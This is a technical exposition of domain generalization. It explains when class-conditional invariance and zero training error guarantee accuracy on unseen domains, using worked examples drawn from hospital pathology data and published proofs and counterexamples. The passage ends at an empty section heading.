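# When invariance and low training error guarantee accuracy on new domains

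## Domains, representations and three kinds of invariance

Domain generalization is the task of training a model on data from several sources so that it also predicts well on data from a source absent from training. Each source, such as a hospital, camera, country or style of picture, is called a *domain*. The task arises when nobody can collect data from every place the model will be used. For example, a company may train a diagnostic model on tissue slides from a few hospitals and then sell it to hundreds of others with different patients, scanners and laboratory practices.

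Much of the research starts from the intuition that if a model's internal representation of the data looks the same in every domain, a decision rule that works in the training domains should also work in a new one. "Looks the same" has at least three precise meanings, which are not interchangeable.

### Tumour detection in five hospitals

A good running example comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for problems of this sort. The input $x$ is a patch of 96 by 96 pixels from a microscope slide of lymph node tissue. The label $y$ records whether the central part of the patch contains tumour. The domain is one of five hospitals in the Netherlands, each with ten slides. Three hospitals supply the 302,436 training patches, a fourth supplies patches to help choose settings, and the fifth supplies the test patches. Slides from different hospitals differ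 mainly in colour, because laboratories stain tissue with different dyes and procedures.

The researchers trained a standard image network from scratch ten times, without any special treatment of hospitals. Average accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Guessing would give 50%. To check whether the fifth hospital's patches were simply harder, they moved one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the difference between hospitals.

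Li, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations*, define a domain as a joint probability distribution $p(x,y)$ over inputs and labels. Under this definition, a hospital is a distribution that assigns a probability to every combination of patch and diagnosis, and the slides on file are a sample from it. *Projection Pursuit CPCANet for Domain Generalization* (2026) adds the usual condition that the unseen domain's distribution differs from that of every training domain. The unseen domain must also have something in common with the training domains, or no method could succeed. Li and colleagues call it "unseen but related", a condition no one can check, and invariance is one attempt to state what "related" means.

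Domain generalization is harder than two related tasks because the developer has no data from the new domain. In domain adaptation, the developer has some of that data, with or without labels. In what Koh and colleagues call subpopulation shift, every test domain already appears in training and only the proportions change.

A neural network for the tumour task has two parts. The *encoder* $h$ turns a patch into a list of numbers, the *representation* $z = h(x)$, and the *head* $f$ turns the representation into a predicted label. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) uses the same hospital data and cuts the network just before its last layer, so its head is a single linear layer. Where to cut the network is a convention, but claims about invariance depend on it, so anyone who reports an invariant representation should name the layer.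 For example, if the encoder does nothing, $z$ is the patch itself and varies between hospitals as much as the stains do.

### Training error, test error and what a sample shows

The 0-1 loss $\ell$ is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so its expected value is the probability of a mistake. With training domains $p_1,\dots,p_n$ and unseen domains $q_1,\dots,q_m$, the training error and the test error are

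$$e_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_i}\big[\ell(f(h(x)),y)\big], \qquad e_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q_j}\big[\ell(f(h(x)),y)\big].$$

Each hospital has equal weight. Errors cannot be negative, so an average of zero means zero at every hospital. But an average of 5% over three hospitals could mean 15% at one and zero at the other two.

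Both quantities are expectations over whole distributions, so a developer cannot observe them directly. A developer can compute the sample training error, which is the share of the training patches that the model gets wrong. A large network can bring this to zero by memorizing its examples (*interpolation*) while the training error itself stays well above zero. Fresh patches from the training hospitals give a better estimate, and the 93.2% accuracy above puts the training error near 7%. Even this estimate may be too low, because the fresh patches came from the same thirty slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches share pixels. New slides from the same hospitals would be a harder test.

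The test data have a similar problem, because all 85,054 patches from the fifth hospital come from just ten slides. The gap between 84.9% and 70.3% suggests how much accuracy can depend on which hospital a developer holds out.

*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the basic training method, chooses the encoder and head that minimize the average loss on the training examples. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives the objective as an average over training domains, like $e_{\text{train}}$ but with a general loss. In practice that loss is a smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss, which is a step function and has no slope for training to follow. The accuracies of Koh and colleagues quoted above are ERM results. Methods for learning invariance typically keep this objective and add a penalty for differences between the training domains' representations.

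### Three meanings of "the same"

Take any two domains $a$ and $b$ from the set under consideration.

- *Marginal invariance*: $p_a(z) = p_b(z)$ for every $z$. With the labels out of sight, the representations from the two hospitals have the same distribution.
- *Class-conditional invariance*: $p_a(z\mid y) = p_b(z\mid y)$ for every $z$ and every label $y$. Tumour patches have the same distribution of representations in both hospitals, and so do normal patches.
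- *Label-conditional invariance*: $p_a(y\mid z) = p_b(y\mid z)$ for every $z$ that occurs in both. A given representation carries the same chance of tumour wherever the patch came from.

Names vary between papers. Galstyan and colleagues call marginal invariance "domain invariance", and Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021) call class-conditional invariance "feature conditional invariance" in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*.

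A made-up example shows how the three kinds of invariance differ. The representation takes only the values 1, 2 and 3. Each row of the table gives the joint probabilities of label and representation at one hospital and adds up to 1. One row is for hospital A, and the others are three possible versions of hospital B, each of which shares one distribution with A.

| | tumour, z=1 | tumour, z=2 | tumour, z=3 | normal, z=1 | normal, z=2 | normal, z=3 |
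|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Hospital B with the same p(z) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hospital B with the same p(z\|y) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Hospital B with the same p(y\|z) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

At hospital A, the values 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A patch with value 1 is always normal, a patch with value 3 is always tumour, and a patch with value 2 is equally likely to be either.

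If B has the same $p(z)$ as A, the totals for the three values are again 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, but a patch at 3 is now tumour with probability 0.75 instead of 1. If B has the same $p(z\mid y)$, 80% of its tumour patches are at 3 and 20% at 2, as at A, and its normal patches also have the same distribution as A's. But only a fifth of B's patches contain tumour, compared with half of A's, so the totals change to 0.64, 0.20 and 0.16, and a patch at 2 is tumour with probability 0.2. If B has the same $p(y\mid z)$, the probability of tumour at each value is the same as at A, but the ambiguous value 2 occurs twice as often.

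A head that predicts tumour when $z=3$ and normal otherwise has an error of 0.10 at hospital A. At hospital B its error is 0.30 if $p(z)$ is the same as at A, 0.04 if $p(z\mid y)$ is the same, and 0.20 if $p(y\mid z)$ is the same. When $p(z\mid y)$ is the same, the head misses one tumour patch in five at both hospitals, and its error is lower at B only because a smaller proportion of B's patches are tumours.

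Real representations never match exactly, so the definitions need a measure of distance. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one event. For a finite set of values it equals

$$d_{\text{TV}}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z |P(z)-Q(z)|,$$

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Tumour patches at hospital A have probabilities 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and at the B with the same $p(y\mid z)$ they have 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The distance is 0.2. Shui and colleagues measure departures from class-conditional invariance this way, with a number $\kappa$ that bounds the distance for every label and every pair of training domains.

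In their list of the kinds of invariance that existing methods enforce, Shui and colleagues write marginal invariance as equality of *mean* representations, which is a weaker condition than equality of distributions. For example, hospital A and the version of hospital B with the same $p(y\mid z)$ both have a mean representation of 2, but their distributions over the three values are 0.2 apart.

### Where the differences come from

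*Label shift* is a difference between domains in how common each label is. In the table, A differs in this way from the B with the same $p(z\mid y)$. Because $p(z) = \sum_y p(z\mid y)\,p(y)$, a change in the label proportions will in general change $p(z)$ even if $p(z\mid y)$ stays the same. Koh and colleagues removed label shift from the tumour data by using equal numbers of tumour and normal patches for each hospital, and Galstyan and colleagues chose the dataset for that reason. They also point out that a test domain with more examples of the easy classes can have a low error that hides a real loss of accuracy, which is why the 0.04 above is misleading. Hospitals outside a benchmark lack this balance because some see older or sicker patients than others.

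Staining produces another kind of difference between domains. The older methods that Li and colleagues criticize matched only $p(z)$ and assumed that the relation $p(y\mid x)$ between input and label was stable. That assumption is plausible where the input causes the label, but in tissue images the disease affects how the cells look. A new stain changes $p(x\mid y)$, the appearance of tumour and normal tissue. By Bayes' rule, $p(y\mid x) = p(x\mid y)\,p(y)/p(x)$, so the chance of tumour given a particular image will usually change too. The relation between representation and label will then be stable only if the encoder makes it stable.

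An encoder must avoid relying on a *spurious feature*, one whose relation to the label changes from domain to domain. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, describe how a stain becomes one. Suppose one hospital contributes mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones. In the pooled data, the first hospital's stain colours predict cancer, and a model can lower its training loss by using them. At a third hospital with similar colours and an ordinary mix of patients, the colours no longer predict cancer.

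Pathology encoders capture the information that such a shortcut requires. Grisi and colleagues tested 20 encoders pretrained on large collections of tissue images, predicting each image's label and hospital by a vote among its nearest neighbours in the representation. On Camelyon images, balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) was 0.93 to 0.99 for tumour versus normal and 0.91 to 1.00 for the hospital. Because the hospital can be predicted this accurately from each representation, none of them is marginally invariant.

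There is also some evidence that the information does harm. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined the mistakes of a nearest-neighbour classifier that sorted images from five medical centres by cancer type. If the centre played no part, about a fifth of the neighbours that voted for the wrong type would come from the same centre as the image. The share was higher for all ten encoders they tried, and for one, Phikon-v2, it was above 95% among the closest such neighbours.

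### Over which domains

Each definition above begins with a set of domains, and a claim of invariance means little until that set is specified. Galstyan and colleagues define a representation as invariant *with respect to* a given family of domains. The family may contain only the training domains, or both the training and test domains. A training method can enforce invariance only across the training domains, because it has no data from any others.

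The table shows that invariance over the training domains alone can imply little about a new domain. Suppose the training domains are hospital A and a second hospital with the same six probabilities. All three kinds of invariance then hold perfectly over the training domains, whichever row describes the new hospital. Invariance over a wider family of domains is an extra assumption about the new hospital and how the encoder responds to it.

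Nor does invariance have anything to do with accuracy on its own. An encoder that sends every patch to the same vector has perfect marginal and class-conditional invariance over all the hospitals in the world, and it is useless. Hence the usual claim has two halves: *it fits the training domains and its representation is invariant, so it will work on the next domain.*

One version of that claim is a theorem, in which zero training error and class-conditional invariance across training and test domains together give zero test error. A developer who offers the tumour detector to a sixth hospital will rarely state the claim so exactly, so the buyer has to ask which invariance the representation has, whether it holds over only the training hospitals or over the sixth as well, how exact it is, and whether the training error is zero or merely small. The buyer also has to ask how the developer knows,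 given that the sixth hospital has not yet supplied any patches.

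## What zero training error and class-conditional invariance prove

Galstyan and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that if the training error is zero and $p(z\mid y)$ is the same in every domain, whether training or test, then the test error is zero.

The head's only input is the representation. If tumour patches at a sixth hospital produce the same distribution of representations as tumour patches at the first, a head that classifies every tumour patch correctly at the first hospital will also do so at the sixth. The same holds for normal patches.

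### The proof line by line

The proof is one paragraph in the paper's supplement. Let $p_1$ be the first training domain, $q$ any test domain, $y$ any label that occurs in $q$, and $A_y$ the set of representations that the head labels $y$. Written out in full, the argument has four steps.

1. The probability that the model is right about a test example with label $y$ is $q(A_y\mid y)$, because the prediction depends on the input only through $z$.
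2. By the invariance premise, $q(A_y\mid y) = p_1(A_y\mid y)$. Two equal distributions give the same probability to every set.
3. Zero training error means zero error in $p_1$. That error equals $\sum_y p_1(y)\,[1-p_1(A_y\mid y)]$, and no term of the sum can be negative. So $p_1(A_y\mid y)=1$ for every label that occurs in $p_1$.
4. Therefore $q(A_y\mid y)=1$, and the model makes no mistakes on label $y$ in $q$. The choice of label and test domain was arbitrary, so the test error is zero.

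"No mistakes" means that mistakes have probability zero. Step 3 assumes that the training error itself is zero, and zero error on a training sample does not guarantee this.

### An example with cats and dogs

Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs, and its encoder has only three possible outputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$. In the training domain, the encoder maps cats to $a$ with probability 0.7 and to $b$ with probability 0.3, and it always maps dogs to $c$. The head labels $a$ and $b$ "cat" and $c$ "dog", so the training error is zero.

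If the same probabilities hold in the test domain, every test cat is at $a$ or $b$ and every test dog is at $c$, so the test error is zero.

Now let 10% of the cats move to $c$ in the test domain only. Their probabilities become 0.63, 0.27 and 0.10, and the head classifies every cat at $c$ as a dog. The model misclassifies 10% of the cats and none of the dogs, so if half the test animals are cats, the test error is 5%. The training data are unchanged, so this error can't be detected from them.

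A better head would not help. Out of every 100 test animals, the encoder now maps 50 dogs and 5 cats to $c$. No head that takes only $z$ as input can separate them, so "dog" is still the best answer there.

### What the proof needs

The proof uses only one training domain, so if the invariance premise holds, accuracy at a single training hospital is enough to establish the conclusion. Additional training hospitals may still help the developer find an invariant encoder or give some evidence that the encoder is invariant.

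Every label in the test domain must also occur in that one training domain. If the test domain contains foxes and the training domain does not, step 3 does not apply to them. The argument still works if the labels are spread over several training domains, because the error is zero in all of them and, for each label, one can use any training domain that contains it.

Galstyan and colleagues assume throughout their paper that there is no label shift, but this proof does not use that assumption. The test error is a weighted average of the errors on each class, so if every class has zero error, the test error is zero whatever the weights. In the first version of the example, it would be zero whether cats made up 50% or 90% of the test data.

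An earlier paper, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020), proves a theorem about one source (training) domain and one target (test) domain. The theorem assumes that $p(z\mid y)$ is the same in both domains but lets the label proportions differ. For any head, the source and target errors then sum to at most twice the worst error on any single class in the source domain. If that worst error is zero, both errors are zero, so Proposition 2 for one training domain and one test domain is a special case of this theorem.

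Tachet des Combes and colleagues also show that the two premises are compatible. If the input fully determines the label, the true label can serve as the representation. Then $p(z\mid y)$ is the same in every domain, whatever the label proportions, and a head can predict the label perfectly. So without label noise, some function of the input always satisfies both premises, though training may not find it.

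The invariance premise is a stronger assumption at an earlier layer. If $p(z\mid y)$ is the same in two domains at one layer, it is the same at every later layer, because later layers compute their values from earlier ones. At the output, $z$ can be the predicted label itself, and the premise is then only that the model mistakes each class for each other class equally often in both domains. If the training error is zero, this is equivalent to the test error being zero. A developer who tells a buyer that a representation is invariant "near the output" is therefore claiming little more than that the model is accurate in the new domain.

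### Sufficient but not necessary

Suppose instead that test cats have representations $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities 0.2, 0.8 and 0. Class-conditional invariance fails, but all the cats are still at $a$ or $b$, and the test error is zero. The table compares this domain with the earlier ones. In the last column, half the animals are cats.

| Domain | cats at a | cats at b | cats at c | total variation distance from training cats | error |
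|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, 10% of cats moved to c | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Test, cats moved from a to b | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The distribution in the last row is five times as far from the training distribution as the one above it, but this shift doesn't reduce accuracy because the cats moved to a place where the training data already had cats.

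This suggests a weaker premise, *support containment*: for each label in the test domain, $q(z\mid y)$ puts no probability where $p(z\mid y)$ puts none. The proof takes two lines. (It is derived here and does not come from Galstyan and colleagues' paper.)

- Let $E_y$ be the set of representations to which the head gives some label other than $y$. Zero training error means that $p(E_y\mid y)=0$.
- By support containment $q(E_y\mid y)=0$ for every label in the test domain, so the test error $\sum_y q(y)\,q(E_y\mid y)$ is zero.

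With several training domains, $p(z\mid y)$ can be the average over all the domains that contain $y$, because the head makes no mistakes in any of them. Each extra domain can then enlarge the region where the head is known to be right.

An example from Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, shows how this works. Each input consists of two numbers, $x_1 = s + \alpha$ and $x_2 = \alpha$. The label is positive when $s$ is at least zero. The offset $\alpha$ depends only on the domain, rather like a stain that shifts every reading at one hospital by the same amount. It is 1 and 2 in the two training domains and 0 in the test domain. Within each class, $s$ is spread evenly over an interval:

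| Domain | offset α | s for positives | s for negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

The representation $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $s$, and a classifier that uses it is 100% accurate in all three domains. But the representation is not class-conditionally invariant even between the two training domains, where the distributions for positives are 0.5 apart. The classifier still works because of support containment, since the training positives together cover 0 to 3, the training negatives together cover −3 to 0, and every test example is inside the range for its class. Neither training domain would be enough alone, because the first has no positives between 0 and 1 and the second has no negatives between −1 and 0.

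Support containment is also the weakest premise that guarantees test accuracy for every head with zero training error. Suppose it fails, so that some region holds test cats but no training cats. Take a head with zero training error and change its label from "cat" to "dog" everywhere in that region. This affects no training cats, because the region has none, and no training dogs, because the original head labeled them all correctly. The new head still has zero training error, but it misclassifies every test cat in the region. (This argument is also derived here.) A particular head may be right in such a region, and a restriction to linear heads may exclude the bad ones, but zero training error alone doesn't show that a head is right there.

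Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, prove a similar result for a whole family of domains. They judge an encoder by the worst head among those that minimize the error in the source domain, and average over pairs of source and target domains. They assume that the best prediction for an input is the same in every domain where that input occurs, and that each of these predictions occurs in every domain. An encoder is then optimal if and only if it keeps enough information for one head to predict as well as possible across all the domains, and its representations occupy the same region in each domain. Containment was enough for the result above, but here the regions must be the same because any domain may be the source or the target.

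Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) reached a related conclusion for $p(z)$, without the labels, in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. They argue that penalizing the distance between two domains is often wasteful. They compare two made-up problems. In the first, the source domain covers the whole target domain, and in the second it leaves a significant part uncovered. The maximum mean discrepancy, a common measure of distance, is smaller for the second problem. Their measure of missing support orders the problems correctly, with 0 for the first and 0.33 for the second.

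*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) replaces the requirement that $p(z)$ be equal in both domains with the requirement that $q(z)/p(z)$ be at most $1+\beta$. It divides the target error into the source error, a term for representations whose labels differ between the domains, and a term for the difference in $p(z)$. The last term is at most $\beta$ times the source error, so it is zero when the source error is zero, however large $\beta$ is. In the example where cats moved from $a$ to $b$, the largest ratio is 0.40/0.15, or about 2.7, at $b$.

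The labelling term can still be as bad as possible. If every test cat is at $c$ and every test dog is at $a$, every prediction is wrong, even though all the test representations are in places the training data occupied and the ratio is below 1.5. Containment within each class rules this out, because no training cat was at $c$.

Full class-conditional invariance does become necessary under a further condition. Tachet des Combes and colleagues reweight the source classes to match the target's label proportions, and suppose that the reweighted source then has the same distribution of representations as the target. If the source and target errors are both zero, $p(z\mid y)$ must then be the same in both domains. A perfect head divides the representations into one region per class, so matching the overall distribution within a region also matches the distribution of that class. Proposition 1 of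 Galstyan and colleagues makes a similar inference from marginal invariance. The result doesn't apply to the domain in the last row of the cat table, because its overall distribution of representations doesn't match. When half of the animals are cats, 10% of the animals in that domain are at $a$, compared with 35% in training.

Zero training error is not necessary for zero test error either. If we swap the roles in the cat example, so that 10% of the *training* cats are at $c$ and no test cats are, the training error is 5% and the test error is zero. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, call optimal performance on the training domains a necessary condition, but they want a model that is optimal in every domain, including those it was trained on.

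### Why the result is not a forecast

A developer has to forecast a model's accuracy on a new domain from what they know before using it there, but the invariance premise is partly about that domain. Galstyan and colleagues note that algorithms usually achieve invariance across the training domains but not across the training and test domains together.

The example from Mahajan and colleagues shows that a model can have zero training error and a class-conditionally invariant representation but still be inaccurate on a new domain. Suppose the encoder outputs $x_1$ alone. In both training domains, positives are spread evenly from 2 to 4 and negatives from −1 to 1, so the representation is perfectly class-conditionally invariant over those domains. A head that predicts "positive" when $x_1$ is at least 1.5 has zero training error. In the test domain, positives are spread evenly from 0 to 2,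 so the head classifies only a quarter of them correctly, and its accuracy is 62.5% when the classes are equally common.

Even that figure depends on an arbitrary choice of threshold. Any threshold between 1 and 2 gives zero training error, and nothing in the training data favours one over another, but test accuracy falls from 75% at a threshold of 1 to 50% at a threshold of 2.

Mahajan and colleagues conclude from this that class-conditional invariance is not sufficient for generalization. Both this conclusion and Proposition 2 are correct. They don't conflict because the proposition assumes invariance over the training and test domains together, whereas $x_1$ is invariant only over the training domains.

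Unlabelled data from the new domain would not settle whether a classifier is accurate there. Johansson and colleagues give an example with points in a square, where the label is positive in the upper half. Source points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target points fill the other two. An encoder may keep either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate. In both cases, $p(z)$ is the same in the two domains and some head has zero source error. In the target domain, the head that uses the vertical coordinate is always right and the head that uses the horizontal coordinate is always wrong. Only target labels could distinguish the two, and a developer who had those labels could measure the test error directly.

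So the second premise has to come from an assumption about how domains differ. A developer might argue, for example, that a new laboratory changes only the colours of a slide and that the encoder discards colour. Vuong and colleagues formalize such assumptions in a model where hidden causal features determine the probability of each label and other features vary with the domain. They assume that inputs that look the same have the same label probabilities, and that the training domains together cover every value of the causal features. An encoder that responds only to the causal features, combined with a head that is optimal on every training domain, is then optimal on every domain in the model. But they say that nobody can verify such sufficient conditions with a limited number of training domains, and that training methods that pursue them only make generalization more likely.

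Without such an assumption, accuracy on a new domain is not guaranteed. Ruan and colleagues prove, under minor conditions, that an encoder chosen using one source domain has no general advantage over one that always outputs the same vector. For every target domain outside the source's support where the chosen encoder does better, there are many where it does strictly worse.

The proposition is easier to use in reverse, once labelled results from the new hospital are available. If a model with zero training error misclassifies patches there whose labels it saw in training, then $p(z\mid y)$ must have changed for at least one of those labels. More specifically, support containment must have failed, so some of the new patches have representations in a region where the training hospitals had no patches of the same class.

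## Choosing the invariance to require

Proposition 2 assumes class-conditional invariance, but many training methods instead penalize differences in $p(z)$ or in $p(y\mid z)$. When the training error is zero, the three kinds of invariance give different guarantees, and one of them has a drawback when hospitals see different mixes of patients.

### When classes swap places

Suppose an encoder has two outputs, 0 and 1, and half the patches at each hospital contain tumour. At the training hospital, the encoder maps normal patches to 0 and tumour patches to 1. At the new hospital, it maps normal patches to 1 and tumour patches to 0. Both outputs have probability 0.5 at both hospitals, so marginal invariance holds exactly. A head that predicts tumour when the output is 1 has a training error of 0 and a test error of 1.

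*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which an encoder creates such a swap by making two domains look alike. Training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and are positive above −1/2. Test inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2 and are positive below 3/2. The rule "positive between −1/2 and 3/2" classifies every input in both domains correctly. Suppose the encoder adds 1 to every training input and subtracts 1 from every test input. Both sets of representations are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the upper half is positive in training and negative in the test domain. Any prediction a head makes at a given point is wrong in exactly one of the two domains, so its two error rates always add up to 1 and it cannot be accurate in both. A method that compared only $p(z)$ across the domains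 would still rate this encoder as perfect.

The other two kinds of invariance both rule out a swap. In the hospital example, tumour patches have $z=1$ in one hospital and $z=0$ in the other, so $p(z\mid y)$ differs. A patch with $z=1$ is certain to be tumour in the first hospital and normal in the second, so $p(y\mid z)$ differs too.

### Marginal invariance with a common classifier

Galstyan and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that if one head can classify all the training and test domains without mistakes, then marginal invariance across those domains (the same $p(z)$ in each) implies that $p(z\mid y)$ is also the same in each.

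The proof takes any two of the domains, $a$ and $b$, and any label $y$.

1. By Bayes' rule, $p_a(z\mid y) = p_a(z)\,p_a(y\mid z)\,/\sum_{z'} p_a(z')\,p_a(y\mid z')$.
2. The common classifier makes no mistakes in $a$, so $p_a(y\mid z)$ is 1 where it labels $z$ as $y$ and 0 elsewhere. The same head makes no mistakes in $b$, so $p_b(y\mid z)$ has the same values.
3. Marginal invariance says that $p_a(z)=p_b(z)$. Replacing every $a$ in the formula by $b$ therefore changes nothing, and $p_a(z\mid y)=p_b(z\mid y)$.

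The sum in step 1 is $p_a(y)$, the share of label $y$ in domain $a$, and step 3 shows that it equals $p_b(y)$. The two premises therefore imply equal label proportions, which Galstyan and colleagues instead assume. If a new hospital has a different share of tumours, a representation with the same $p(z)$ cannot have a perfect common classifier.

This proof needs a stronger premise than the proposition states. Galstyan and colleagues express the common-classifier premise as $e_2'=0$, where $e_2'$ is the test-domain error of the head with the lowest error on an equal mixture of all the training and test domains. That head may still make errors on the training domains, but the proof needs one with no errors on any domain. The following counterexample, derived here, shows that the proposition can fail under the stated premise.

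| | y=0, z=0 | y=0, z=1 | y=1, z=0 | y=1, z=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Test domain | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

In both domains, $z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so marginal invariance holds. The label $y$ always equals $z$ in the test domain and equals it with probability 0.9 in the training domain. The best head for the mixture predicts $y=z$, because that is right 95% of the time for either value of $z$. This head makes no mistakes in the test domain, so $e_2'=0$. But $p(z=1\mid y=1)$ is 1 in the test domain and 0.9 in the training domain, so class-conditional invariance fails.

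The training error here is 0.1, but even zero training error does not always close the gap. Take one training domain and two test domains, with the classes swapped between training and test as in the hospital example. The test domains outweigh the training domain in the mixture, so the best head for the mixture fits the test domains perfectly and $e_2'=0$. The trained head fits the training domain perfectly and $p(z)$ is the same in every domain, yet the trained head is wrong about every test example.

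With more training domains than test domains, zero training error does close it. Let $f$ be the trained head and $g$ the best head for the mixture, and suppose that $f$ is never wrong in training and $g$ is never wrong in the test domains. Wherever they disagree, $g$ is wrong in training and $f$ is wrong in the test domains. Because $p(z)$ is the same in every domain, they disagree with the same probability $m$ in each. With $n$ training and $k$ test domains, the errors summed over all domains are $nm$ for $g$ and $km$ for $f$. Since $g$ is the best head for the mixture, $nm\le km$, so $m$ must be zero if $n>k$. Then $f$ is itself a perfect common classifier. (This argument is also derived here.) The tumour benchmark has three training hospitals and one test hospital, so this result applies to it whenever the training error is zero.

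A simpler repair is to require zero error on the whole mixture. Proposition 2 doesn't use $e_2'$, so the gap does not affect it.

Unlabelled patches from a new hospital are enough to compare its $p(z)$ with that of the training hospitals, which makes Proposition 1 appealing. But we cannot tell from these patches whether a common classifier exists, as the example from Johansson and colleagues in the previous section showed.

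### The cost of matching when label proportions differ

Equal label proportions are rare outside balanced benchmarks, and where the proportions differ, marginal invariance guarantees mistakes. Suppose domains $a$ and $b$ have the same $p(z)$, and tumours make up a share $t_a$ of the patches in one and $t_b$ in the other. The head's only input is $z$, so it predicts tumour for the same share $s$ of patches in both. If the true share is $t_a$ and the predicted share is $s$, at least $|t_a-s|$ of the predictions must be wrong. The same holds in $b$, so the two errors satisfy

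$$e_a+e_b \;\ge\; |t_a-s|+|t_b-s| \;\ge\; |t_a-t_b|.$$

If tumours make up 50% of the patches at one hospital and 90% at the other, the errors add up to at least 0.4. The choice of $s$ only affects how this error is split between the hospitals. With $s=0.7$, each has an error of at least 0.2. If the model is trained at the first hospital and has zero training error, $s$ must be 0.5 and the error at the second is at least 0.4. A model that labelled every patch at the second hospital as a tumour would have an error of only 0.1 there.

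Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound of this kind for two domains, and Vuong and colleagues restate it for any pair of domains as Theorem 4.1. The theorem also covers representations that match only approximately:

$$D\big(p_a(y),p_b(y)\big)\;\le\; D\big(p_a(z),p_b(z)\big)+e_a+e_b,$$

where $D$ is one of several measures of distance and the errors may be general losses. The inequality also holds for total variation distance with the 0-1 loss, by an argument like the one above. If the two hospitals' representations are 0.25 apart, the errors must add up to at least 0.15. If they are 0.4 or more apart, the bound allows both errors to be zero.

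Tachet des Combes and colleagues give a version that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ. If the representation is invariant and the source error is zero, the target error exceeds half the divergence between the label distributions. For shares of 50% and 90%, this lower bound is only about 0.07 (with logarithms to base 2), so the simple count gives a much stronger bound. They call methods that pursue marginal invariance and low source error "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ.

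A developer can detect this problem during training if two training hospitals have different shares of tumours, because enforcing marginal invariance then raises the training error. If only the new hospital has a different share, the developer can't detect the problem from the training error.

*Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization* (Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2019) studies the version of this problem that appears in the training data. One of its examples is a dataset of physical activities recorded by wearable devices, where each user is a domain. The mix of activities varies from user to user because some unathletic users avoided jogging and climbing stairs, and the organizers added other activities only after the first users had finished.

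They measure invariance by entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity. $H(d)$ is the uncertainty about which domain an example came from, and $H(d\mid z)$ is what remains once the representation is known. Perfect marginal invariance means that $H(d\mid z)=H(d)$, because the representation gives no clue to the domain. Their proof that this conflicts with accuracy rests on one inequality:

$$H(d\mid z)\;\le\; H(d\mid y)+H(y\mid z).$$

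If the representation determines the label, the last term is zero and $H(d\mid z)$ is at most $H(d\mid y)$. When labels and domains are related, $H(d\mid y)$ is smaller than $H(d)$, so full marginal invariance is impossible. For example, if the diagnosis is related to the hospital, a representation that determines the diagnosis also contains information about the hospital.

Akuzawa and colleagues therefore aim for $H(d\mid z)=H(d\mid y)$, the most invariance that perfect accuracy allows. For two equally large hospitals with tumour shares of 50% and 90%, $H(d)$ is 1 bit and $H(d\mid y)$ is about 0.85 bits. Someone who knew only the diagnosis could guess the hospital correctly 70% of the time by choosing the second hospital for tumours and the first for normal tissue. A *domain probe*, a classifier trained to tell from the representation which domain it came from, can therefore also be right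 70% of the time when the encoder has kept only the diagnosis, so 50% is the wrong target for a buyer to set for the probe here.

This compromise is closer to class-conditional invariance than its name suggests. When the representation determines the label, $H(d\mid z)$ equals $H(d\mid z,y)$, and that reaches $H(d\mid y)$ only if the representation gives no further clue to the domain among examples with the same label. That is class-conditional invariance over the training domains. (The equivalence is derived here.)

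Their training method, AFLAC, modifies a common adversarial scheme in which one network learns to predict the domain from $z$ while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. In AFLAC, the encoder instead learns to make the predicted domain probabilities for an example with label $y$ match $p(d\mid y)$, the proportion of examples with that label that come from each domain. Akuzawa and colleagues report that, on synthetic data and three real datasets, AFLAC is more accurate than methods that enforce plain domain invariance.

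### Requiring invariance within each class

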